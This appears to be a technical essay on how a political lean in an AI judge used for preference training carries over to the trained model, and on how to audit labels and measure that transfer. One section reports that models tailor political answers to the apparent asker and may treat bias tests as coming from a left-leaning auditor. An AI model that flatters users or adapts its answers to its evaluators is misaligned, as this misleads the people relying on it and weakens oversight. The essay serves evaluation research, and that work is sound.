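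Finally, ordinary responses vary in quality far more than number lists do, and that variation could hide a faint preference. But ordinary text also offers more ways for a preference to show. Even in the experiment with invented words, one policy sometimes wrote real words that suggest a slug, such as "squishy" and "gooey", and a slug-loving judge rewarded them. The researchers found that the other 17 results held without that combination, but they had a list of banned words and only two animals to check for.

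A history essay or a letter to a landlord contains many more hints of this kind. A judge might prefer a letter because it appeals to tenants' rights, or because it stresses personal responsibility, and a filter for political prompts would probably keep both letters. This would be ordinary political influence in mild form, and it may be more likely than hidden signals to let a lean survive when political prompts are removed.

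## Which kind of neutrality a judge should be told to reward

A developer who tells a judge to prefer the more neutral response still has to define "neutral". At least six definitions are common, and each would lead the judge to reward different answers.

| Criterion | What the judge rewards |
|---|---|
| Declining to take sides | Answers that give no opinion, including refusals |
| All reasonable views | Answers that present every position a reasonable person might hold |
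| Midpoint | Answers equally far from a left-wing and a right-wing answer |
| Equal treatment | The same quality of help for mirrored requests, such as essays for and against gun control |
| Equal approval | Answers that people on both sides approve of to the same degree |
| Accuracy | Answers that match the evidence, whichever side it favours |

The reward that Phan and colleagues designed uses the midpoint, while Anthropic's published traits combine not taking sides with respect for several views.

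### One question under six criteria

Suppose a user asks, "Should our country adopt a carbon tax?" The answer depends partly on values, such as how much people today should pay to protect later generations. But one relevant fact is well established: burning fossil fuels is warming the climate. The policy writes three responses:

1. Response 1 explains that a carbon tax is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, and adds that adopting one is a political choice on which it takes no side.
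2. Response 2 gives equal space to the case for the tax and the case against. The case against includes the claim that the warming is natural, which the response doesn't correct.
3. Response 3 states that fossil fuels are warming the climate, explains that a tax would cut emissions but raise energy bills, and concludes that the country should adopt it.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
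| Declining to take sides | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| All reasonable views | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 1 |
| Midpoint | Responses 1 and 2 (tie) | – | Response 3 |
| Equal treatment | No ranking | – | – |
| Equal approval | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 1 |
| Accuracy | Response 3 | Response 1 | Response 2 |

Each response comes first under at least one criterion. The equal-approval ranking is a guess, since only a survey could settle it.

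Equal treatment can't be used to rank the responses, because the judge would have to compare answers to two different requests. Response 3, for example, might pass if the policy were just as willing to endorse a conservative proposal. The criterion is therefore awkward for preference training, since DPO and GRPO both compare responses to the same prompt. It works better as a test of the finished policy.

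The criteria differ most on Response 2's claim that the warming is natural. The claim puts the response last on accuracy, but it does not lower the score under the midpoint criterion and may even win approval from opponents of the tax. Under the all-views criterion, the judge has to decide whether the claim is a reasonable view, which is partly a factual judgement.

A fourth response could avoid most of these problems by stating that fossil fuels are warming the climate and then giving the best case for and against the tax, without a verdict. It would do well under nearly every criterion. But a judge looking for the midpoint might still prefer Response 2. Americans on the left are more likely to accept that humans are causing warming, so the judge could mistake a statement of fact for a left-wing slant.

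### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral, because a moderate position is still political, staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's effects are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know. They also point to technical obstacles: models learn from biased data and labellers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer by chance.

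These arguments show that no answer is neutral by every standard, but they don't rule out an answer that is neutral by one particular standard. Fisher and colleagues accept that narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind them.

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) treats political neutrality as a set of tests that no model can pass all at once. It cites the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold together. Roughly, a neutral procedure relies on no disputed values, a neutral aim means not trying to favour either side, and a neutral effect means that neither side gains. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A judge could hardly reward it anyway, because the judge reads the response but doesn't see how it changes people's opinions.

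Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several conflicting measures of neutrality so that different people's ideas of it all count. This is good advice for testing a model, but it is harder to follow in training, where the judge has to mark one response as better and so needs a rule for which measure takes priority.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving related information without answering directly, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling a biased answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: treating users and topics consistently, matching each user's own politics, and publishing the system's biases. The eighth is to let people choose among many models with different leans. A judge could easily reward the first four. Rewarding a match with the user's politics would be riskier, since it would teach the model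 being trained to tell people what they want to hear.

They also decided which approach suited each type of question, then tested which ones models used. They wanted direct answers about voting and universal human rights, for example, and several views on contested political opinions. GPT-4o answered 88.6% of the voting questions and 64.6% of the rights questions directly, and gave several views on 99.3% of the opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious, giving several views on 68.8% of the rights questions and avoiding another 16.7%. Llama 3.3 took a side without saying so on 8.1% of the opinion questions, and DeepSeek's R1 did so on 20.8%.

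GPT-4o also classified the answers, so its good results should be treated with some caution. Two people checked 15 answers per dataset, with 75% agreement. The models are now old, but the results on human rights show a lasting problem with telling a judge to reward several views on everything. Claude's answers were good by that standard, even though the researchers thought the questions should get a direct answer.

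### Refusals, multiple views and the midpoint

Declining to take sides is safe and easy for users to understand. However, Fisher and colleagues point out that it can deprive people of information they need, for example when members of a minority group ask about their rights. It can also create a lean if the policy refuses one side's requests more often than the other's. A judge with this criterion would reward the policy for saying less. Phan and colleagues multiplied their reward by helpfulness to prevent this.

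Presenting all reasonable views gives users more information and leaves the decision to them. The main difficulty is deciding which views are reasonable. A judge that accepts too many will reward false balance, as with the claim that global warming is natural, while one that is too strict may exclude views it disagrees with, so its own lean could still affect the labels. Answers also get longer and harder to follow as they cover more views.

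The political midpoint is a more precise target, and it limits how far a judge's lean can move the model being trained. But the midpoint varies by country and period. A state-run health service is a left-wing idea in the United States, while in Britain the main parties of the left and right have both long supported one. In the nineteenth century, the midpoint on votes for women would have fallen well short of equal rights, and a model trained to stay there would have presented restrictions on women's voting as the balanced view.

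One reply is that the midpoint should move because a neutral source should reflect the debate people are actually having. This is a reasonable way to describe public opinion, but it gives no reason to think the midpoint is correct. A developer who uses a moving midpoint should at least state its country and period, and update the anchor texts as politics changes.

A judge that rewards equal treatment doesn't have to decide where the political centre is. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that expresses similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. But requests that look alike can deserve different answers. If only one of two politicians has a fraud conviction, equally harsh profiles would mislead the reader. The criterion also sets no minimum standard, since a model that refuses both requests treats them equally.

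### Equal approval from both sides

Another approach is to survey people on each side of an issue and choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* suggests this method, and Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define it formally and test it on a large scale in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

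For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the two sides' average approval, from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard any response if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

$$y_x^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \big|s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)\big|$$

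Here are some invented scores for the carbon-tax responses:

| Response | Supporters of the tax | Opponents of the tax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (takes no side) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Response 2 (both cases, uncorrected claim) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Response 3 (facts and a verdict) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Response 1 has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer Response 2, so the first step eliminates Response 1. Response 2 then wins because its gap is smaller than Response 3's. The first step keeps the criterion from rewarding answers that both sides dislike equally.

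For the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI responses on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The researchers adapted 200 questions, ranging from neutral to strongly worded, from Reddit posts and collected eight responses to each. Five were ordinary answers from different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three. Two of these each argued for one side, and the third was a balanced response with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

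Each participant gave their own position on four issues and rated one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. The approval scale measures agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 is the middle option and 0.75 is "agree". The last column of the table shows how often each response met the formal definition of neutrality.

| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Neutral response on |
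|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The two GPT responses give the cleanest comparison because the same model wrote both. Asking it for balance raised approval by 8 points among conservatives and lowered it by 3 among liberals. Grok's ordinary answers had almost no gap in approval between the two sides, but both sides usually preferred another response.

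On average, people's approval was less than 10% lower for a balanced response than for one that argued only for their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Some people object to seeing the other side at all, including one participant who wrote that there are "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

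The wording of the survey question matters too. When the researchers asked whether the response was fair rather than whether people approved of it, the loss was 2% or less. A judge told to predict perceived fairness might therefore reward somewhat different answers from one told to predict approval.

This kind of neutrality has an advantage over the midpoint because the sides can differ from issue to issue. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide. On such issues, an answer halfway between left and right may not be halfway between supporters and opponents.

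The most serious objection is that people can approve of false statements, as the scores for Response 2 illustrate. Stray and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by studying questions about values. They expect the criterion to favour accurate answers on factual questions too, because each side will object to the other's misleading arguments. They have not tested this. Supporters of the tax might mark Response 2 down heavily for its claim about natural warming, or they might hardly notice the claim.

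Critics also argue that treating two sides equally can preserve an existing imbalance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that the criterion gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. Someone still has to choose the sides. The researchers suggest including any position that enough people hold, which is more objective than asking a judge what is reasonable, but would also let in popular falsehoods.

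Developers can't survey thousands of people about every pair of responses used in preference training, so an AI judge would have to predict each side's approval. If it underestimated how much a phrase annoys conservatives, its labels would lean left even though its instructions were fair. Developers can check for this before training by comparing the judge's predictions with survey ratings from both sides.

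### Accuracy first, then balance

The argument for rewarding accuracy is that a false statement is still unfair when it balances a true one. People who ask about a carbon tax need to know that the climate is warming, whatever their politics.

However, accuracy can't settle disputes about values, which is also why Hagendorff's argument from honesty falls short. A judge told only to reward accuracy might treat its own view of whether a carbon tax is worth the cost as the correct answer. Even on factual matters, the judge's lean could affect what it counts as established.

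A developer could instead tell the judge to first mark down any response that states a falsehood or presents an established fact as doubtful. Among the remaining responses, the judge would then prefer the one that gives the best case for each side on questions of value, and it would penalize empty answers. For the carbon tax, this favours the fourth response, which states the facts plainly and sets out both cases.

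This seems the most defensible instruction for ordinary political questions, although requests for a one-sided essay would need a separate rule. The judge would still have to separate facts from values, which is difficult when experts disagree about a policy's likely effects. No published experiment appears to have trained the same model under several of these criteria to compare how much of the judge's lean it picks up under each.

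### A principle about balancing political sides

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 185 principles for guiding a judge. One is to choose the response that "carefully balances all sides when it comes to controversial political issues". This principle came from an earlier project in which Americans suggested and voted on rules for AI, and it was among the 20 suggestions they disagreed on most.

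Llama 3 8B, acting as judge, applied each principle to 1,800 pairs of responses. On average, its choice matched people's preference 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *C3AI* gives no separate result for the political principle, which belonged to a group about harm, reliability and balance. For that group, the odds of a match were 1.58 to 1, a probability of about 61%.

The group with "AI neutrality" in its name did worst, with odds of 1.39 to 1, or about 58%. But its principles are mostly about other things, such as not offending people from different cultures and not implying that the AI has feelings, so the result is not evidence that political neutrality is unpopular. Matching people's preferences is also different from judging politics fairly, since people may prefer answers that agree with them.

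Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained two models on labels from a judge that followed either all 58 principles in an early Anthropic constitution or 15 of them. The political principle was not included. Another copy of Llama 3 8B compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, using each of the 58 principles in turn. On average across the principles, it preferred the trained models' answers only about 46% of the time.

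The trained models did better on some specific prohibitions, such as avoiding aggression (63%), but badly on some broad ideals, such as recognizing universal rights to equality (25% to 29%). The experiment used one small model and conversations about harmful requests, so the results may not apply to politics. They do suggest that an instruction to "balance all sides" could have little effect on the trained model, and that a developer should test narrower instructions, such as one against adding caveats to only one side's claims.

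### What OpenAI and the US government ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One principle, "Seek the truth together", is to help users make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists more specific rules, including "Assume an objective point of view" and a rule about presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. These are user-level rules, so a user can override them, for example by asking for a one-sided essay.

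OpenAI's test for political bias, published in October 2025, is closer to an instruction for a judge. Its grader penalizes a model for presenting political opinions as its own, giving one-sided coverage the user didn't request, dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, or refusing political questions without good reason. These criteria combine not taking sides with presenting all legitimate views, and they rule out most refusals.

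None of the five criteria scores factual accuracy. On the carbon-tax question, the grader would probably penalize Response 1 for not engaging and Response 3 for its verdict, while Response 2 could go unpenalized despite its false claim. This omission would be a problem if a developer used the five criteria as a judge's only instructions. It is not a flaw in the test as a measure of bias, because OpenAI has other rules about honesty.

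President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that the US government buys to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the December guidance to federal agencies from White House budget director Russell Vought, quotes the order's definitions. Truth-seeking models prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Neutrality means that models do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and that developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

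Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and told them to include the two principles in new contracts for language models. Agencies can ask vendors for the methods and results of bias tests, and the guidance suggests paired prompts on political topics as one test. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause implementing these principles. Under the clause, a system's default behaviour must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, including with paired prompts where feasible, and correct at their own expense any systematic bias the government finds. If they fail to, the department can withhold payment or end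 the contract.

The difference in wording matters when a lean comes from a judge. The order's rule for developers covers what they intentionally build in, so a developer who unknowingly used a slanted judge might not break it. The Department of Energy's clause covers a systematic lean whether or not anyone intended it.

Read literally, the clause also conflicts with its own demand for accuracy, because a truthful model disfavours the viewpoint that recent warming is natural. Neither document explains which principle takes priority when they conflict, so a developer who copied both into a judge's instructions would leave the choice to the judge.

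Both documents provide for disclosures about system prompts, bias tests and later modifications by resellers. Neither specifically covers which model labelled the preference data or what instructions it followed, although a vendor's training summary might include this.

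## How transfer from judge to model could be detected

A developer can look for a political lean in the judge's labels before training and in the policy afterwards, but neither measurement alone shows transfer. To test whether the judge's lean caused the policy's, the developer has to train several policies that differ only in which judge labelled their preference data.

### Auditing the labels before training

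A label audit takes the least compute of any check because it requires no training. The developer gives the judge its usual instructions and measures its label lean on matched pairs of political responses. The pairs should resemble the training data, since a judge might treat a full-length answer differently from a one-sentence statement.

The judge should see every pair in both orders. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat two countries alike in legally identical conflicts. Each model answered the same request twice, with the aggressor and the target swapped the second time. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how unevenly the two answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15. When the researchers reversed the order of the answers, Claude gave the same total for only 44% of pairs, so they averaged the scores from the two orders. In a label audit, a verdict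 that changes with the order can count as a tie.

Hiding identities helps show whether the judge is reacting to who is involved. Abboud and colleagues replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y", and also removed capitals, leaders and other identifying details. When they replaced only the names, a second judge could still identify both countries in about 45% of the pairs on active conflicts. Removing the other details as well cut this to 10%.

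Masking the countries barely changed Claude's scores for unevenness, but it changed which country Claude thought the answers favoured. Among the pairs involving Israel in which Claude named a favoured side, it named Israel 78% of the time with the countries visible and 50% with them hidden. For the United States, the figure fell from 79% to 54%. An audit that recorded only the size of the imbalance would have missed this change. The researchers caution that masking also removes background knowledge that the judge might legitimately use, so the change is not proof of bias.

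Masking is less useful for domestic politics, because an argument for gun control is still left-leaning without the word "Democrat". Swapping party labels is a better test. The developer writes one response about an invented bill, makes a copy that attributes the bill to the other party, and has the judge score both. Only the party label differs, so it must be the cause of any consistent gap between the scores.

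Even when the developer matches the pairs carefully, one side's responses may be slightly better. Human ratings can reveal this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered one feature of a response at a time, then compared how strongly it predicted the choices of preference models and people. The models often relied on such features more than people did. In a political audit, the feature would be the side a response takes, and the raters should include equal numbers from the left and the right.

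Suppose Democrats choose the left-leaning response in 70% of pairs and Republicans choose it in 34%. The average is 52%, which suggests that the left-leaning responses are a little better overall. A judge that chooses them 60% of the time is therefore 8 percentage points above the human benchmark, although it is 10 points above an even split.

Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In an early stage of *Poli-Bias*, annotators reviewed an AI judge's scores and accepted 80.6% of them. The researchers considered this agreement inflated and ran a separate blind study with two annotators. On randomly chosen pairs, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, and Claude agreed with them at 0.69. On the pairs where the two AI judges disagreed most, the annotators still agreed with each other at 0.67, but Claude's agreement with them fell to 0.24.

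Matched pairs show what a judge does when quality is equal, but equal quality may be rare in a real dataset. To audit the actual labels, a developer could fit weights to the judge's choices, as Gaebler and colleagues did to build their reward, and check whether liberal argument gets a larger weight than conservative argument. If the judge's instructions include anchor texts, the developer would need to check those too, as Phan and colleagues did when they compared possible anchor writers.

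### How many pairs an audit needs

A fair judge would choose the left-leaning response in about half of perfectly matched pairs. The number of pairs needed to detect a departure from this is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2} = \frac{1.96}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the excess over 50%, written as a proportion. The 1.96 on the left sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lean if it exists, and 0.25 is the variance of a single even choice. (The second 1.96 is a coincidence.)

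| Judge picks the left response | Label lean | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | about 195 |
| 55% | 10 points | about 780 |
| 52% | 4 points | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 2 points | about 19,600 |

Halving the lean quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. Small leans are still worth detecting, because in theory even a judge with a 52–48 lean can produce a policy that favours one side 69% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

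Real audits need more pairs than the table suggests. If swapping the order within a pair changes the judge's verdict in 30% of pairs, a developer needs about 1,100 pairs to get 780 clear verdicts. Pairs on the same topic also tend to produce similar verdicts, which increases the number needed. With $m$ pairs per topic and a correlation of $\rho$ between their verdicts, that number grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 20 pairs per topic and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which raises 780 to about 2,260.

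A developer can't reach the number by having ten judges label 78 pairs each. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared two ways of analysing the votes of ten judges on samples of 100 pairs. On one set of questions, treating every vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, while treating each pair as one observation did so in only 52%.

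Failing to find a lean does not prove there is none. If a judge splits 780 pairs evenly, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46.5% to 53.5%. A small overall lean can also hide a large one on a single issue. Checking 20 topics for a 55–45 lean takes about 780 pairs per topic, or 15,600 in all. Chance alone would produce about one false alarm across those 20 checks.

### Changing only the judge

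If the audit finds judges with different leans, the developer can test whether the difference carries over to the trained model by changing the judge and keeping the starting model, prompts, written criterion and settings the same. With DPO, the candidate responses also stay the same, and they need to differ in political lean.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment outside politics in *Judging the Judges*. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO under five judges and found that the judges were not interchangeable, even though all used the same scoring guide. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. On a science test, the averages over five training runs ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

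A political version needs at least a left-leaning judge, a right-leaning judge and a neutral one. It also needs a control with shuffled labels, with the winner of each pair picked at random. With GRPO, the equivalent is to shuffle the judge's scores among the answers in a group. The control shows how much the training procedure changes the trained model when the labels contain no information. Harris and colleagues included a similar control in their political experiment by attaching viewpoint descriptions to answers at random.

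Each condition also needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training, such as the order of the data. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment did not include pairs of models trained on the same mix of feedback, so some of the disagreement between their Democratic and Republican twins may be training noise.

In these invented results, each score is the percentage of the policy's test answers that lean right minus the percentage that lean left. The starting model scores −20, with 60% of its answers leaning left and 40% leaning right. In matched pairs, the left-leaning judge picks the left response 60% of the time, the neutral judge 50% and the right-leaning judge 40%.

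| Seed | Left-leaning judge | Neutral judge | Right-leaning judge | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −33 | −28 | −19 | −20 |
| 2 | −26 | −21 | −20 | −23 |
| 3 | −35 | −26 | −22 | −21 |
| 4 | −27 | −22 | −15 | −18 |
| 5 | −29 | −28 | −24 | −23 |
| Average | −30 | −25 | −20 | −21 |

Subtracting the right-leaning judge's average from the left-leaning judge's gives the transfer:

$$\text{transfer} = -30 - (-20) = -10$$

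The policy trained on the left-leaning judge's labels ended up 10 points further left than the other policy. The two judges' labels differed in lean by 40 points, so a quarter of that difference carried over to the policies.

The right-leaning judge offset a leftward shift of 5 points, which is how far the neutral judge's policy moved. A before-and-after comparison would have missed this effect, because the right-leaning judge's policy started and finished at −20. Shuffled labels account for only 1 of the 5 points. The other 4 must come from something that the neutral judge's labels rewarded, perhaps a written criterion that favours left-leaning answers.

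The five seeds give differences of 14, 6, 13, 12 and 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 5 to 15 points. A developer who ran only one seed might have reported 5 or 14. With this much variation, detecting a transfer of 3 points would take about 17 pairs of runs. Adding test questions would not remove the variation between runs. Kim and Choi trained up to 28 pairs per combination in their animal experiments for the same reason.

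Commercial judges differ in more than politics. In *Judging the Judges*, the policy trained with one judge reached the length limit in 97% of its test answers, compared with 16% for the policy trained with another. If longer answers contain more caveats, a judge's preference for length could look like a political lean in a political test.

One way to separate the effect of a judge's politics from that of its other preferences is to give a single judge model different leans through instructions or fine-tuning. This isolates politics better, but an artificial lean may not behave like one acquired in ordinary training. Another way is to use many commercial judges and check whether the trained models' leans rise steadily with the leans measured in their judges' labels. The judges' preferences for long or cautious answers could then explain the result only if they happened to vary in step with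 the judges' politics.

### Who seems to be asking

The judge-swap design can still give a wrong result if the political test measures something other than political lean. Models adapt their answers to the person who seems to be asking, and a change in how they adapt can look like a change in lean.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* measured in April 2026 how six leading models change their political answers to suit the person asking, using the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt included the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." It rose to between 85% and 93% when the sentence named a progressive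 Democrat instead.

The conservative introduction moved the models eight times as far as the progressive one on the researchers' main measure, which compares the models' answers with each party's. This is partly because the answers were already mostly on the Democratic side and had less room to move left. The researchers also suggest that models treat the usual test as the work of a left-leaning academic. When asked what answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time with no introduction and 87% with the progressive introduction. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

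A judge that rewards agreeing with users could therefore produce a false sign of transfer. Suppose judge A does this more than judge B, and the resulting policies score as follows:

| Apparent questioner | Policy trained with judge A | Policy trained with judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | −30 | −20 |
| Progressive | −40 | −24 |
| Conservative | +25 | +5 |

The two rows that indicate who is asking show that judge A's policy agrees more with whoever that seems to be. The standard test alone, which doesn't say who is asking, would suggest that judge A made its policy more left-wing. If the policy had simply picked up a left lean, we would expect it to be to the left of the other policy in all three rows.

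The test should vary both the questioner's identity and their stated opinions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that the models most swayed by a user's opinions were not always those most swayed by a description of the user.

On the Political Compass Test, a judge that rewarded agreement in general could seem to have passed on a right-wing lean. By the April study's count, 36 of the test's 62 statements are right-wing and 20 are left-wing, so a model that mildly agreed with every statement would score about 0.26 to the right on a scale from −2 to +2.

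Answers to paired prompts always differ somewhat, even when the requests are similar. When Abboud and colleagues changed only the opening line of a prompt, without swapping the countries, the average unevenness score was 2.54. Swapping the countries gave 3.78 on the same items, so ordinary variation between answers accounted for about two thirds of that higher score. A test of a trained policy should include a similar baseline, such as two differently worded requests for the same side.

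Comparisons between policy models should keep the language and type of question fixed. Barmettler found that changing the prompt language changed 42% to 50% of two models' referendum votes, and also found a gap between questionnaire answers and votes.

### What agreement between graders can show

Researchers usually have a language model grade the trained model's open-ended answers, and often cite its agreement with other graders as evidence of reliability. In Anthropic's paired-prompts test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters.

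Those percentages are less impressive than they look because most pairs passed. The six models in the test averaged about 90% for even-handedness. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The graders also differed most on Llama 4, which had more failures. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one side's answer was noticeably clearer or more persuasive, while Claude failed them.

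AI graders can agree less well with people. Fu and colleagues had three models and three human raters score the political stance of 100 responses, then compared the two groups' average scores. The correlation was 0.626, so the models' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human scores. The researchers chose the condition in which the AI graders agreed least, so typical agreement may be better. The human raters were volunteers from the researchers' lab, not a politically balanced group.

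The same graders agreed closely on where answers stood initially, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less on how far an answer moved after the user gave an identity and an opinion, with correlations ranging from 0.38 to 0.76. Transfer is also a difference, so agreement on each policy's overall lean may overstate how well graders measure transfer.

Even perfect agreement would not rule out a shared lean. Suppose each grader's score for an answer is

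$$s_i = t + b + e_i$$

where $t$ is the answer's true position, $b$ is a bias that all the graders share, and $e_i$ is grader $i$'s own error. If $b$ is the same for every answer, it has no effect on the correlation between graders, since adding 15 points to every score leaves their order and spacing unchanged. Averaging many graders reduces the individual errors but leaves $b$ untouched. The judges in *PoliticsBench*, for example, agreed closely with one another but placed a balanced text left of centre on average.

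Shared errors are common where there are trusted answers to check against. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten small judges choosing the better of two responses. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Three leading judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

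None of these tests measured political lean, but they show that using judges from different companies does not guarantee independence. Shared errors are also harder to detect on political questions, because many have no correct answer to check against. The human comparison should therefore include raters from both sides.

A shared bias matters less for measuring transfer than for claiming that a model is neutral, because a constant error cancels when we subtract one policy's score from the other's. Fu and colleagues rely on a similar assumption. The assumption fails if the bias depends on the text, for example if the grader treats caveats as left-wing and one policy writes more of them. The grader should also not be one of the training judges, since a policy trained to please a judge may score well with it for that reason alone.

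In *Poli-Bias*, the two judges agreed more on comparisons between conditions than on the scores themselves. The second judge, GLM-4.7, gave every model higher unevenness scores than Claude did, but reached the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. A transfer estimate is more credible when several graders support it, although the graders could still share a bias that depends on the text.

### Correcting AI labels with human labels

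If the audit finds a lean, the developer could use debiased DPO, the method that Xia and colleagues proposed in February 2026 for removing a judge's bias with a smaller set of human labels. The corrected training loss is

$$\hat{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \hat{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \big(\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss on all the AI-labelled data. The sum runs over the $n$ pairs that people and the judge both labelled, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$ under each label. The weight $w_i$ corrects for human-labelled responses that came from a different model, and equals 1 if they came from the same model.

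Suppose the judge prefers the left-leaning response in 60% of otherwise similar pairs, and a balanced group of people prefers it in 50%. A correction subtracts the 10-point difference, so the model trains as if the left-leaning response had been preferred in 50% of pairs.

The correction is only as precise as the estimate of that difference. If the judge and the human raters disagree on 40% of the shared pairs, 200 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, nearly as large as the lean. With 2,000 pairs, the margin falls to about 3 points. The less often the judge disagrees with people, the fewer human labels the correction requires, which fits the theoretical results in the paper. The shared pairs must also cover the relevant topics, because labels on abortion are not direct evidence of the judge's lean on gun control.

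In the main tests, the researchers flipped 40% of the original labels to imitate a flawed judge, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the data. On a dialogue task, the policy trained with ordinary DPO beat the reference answers 55.3% of the time. The corrected policy beat them 67.1% of the time, close to the 68.0% for a policy trained entirely on correct labels.

But the labels were flipped at random, and random errors don't favour either political side. A more realistic test used a small Qwen model as the judge and a larger one in place of human raters. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model supplied all the labels. The small model's errors were presumably not random, so this is better evidence that the method can handle a real judge's bias. However, the larger model also graded the results. The formula should work for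 a political lean in principle, but nobody seems to have tested it on one.

### Combining several judges

Averaging the preferences of several judges can cancel leans that point in opposite directions. If one judge has a label lean of 20 points to the left and another 20 points to the right, the average lean is zero. If both lean left, by 20 and 10 points, the average is still 15 points to the left.

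Majority voting can make a shared lean worse. Suppose nine judges each prefer the left-leaning response 55% of the time and choose independently of one another. The majority will prefer it 62% of the time, because the vote discards how close the result was.

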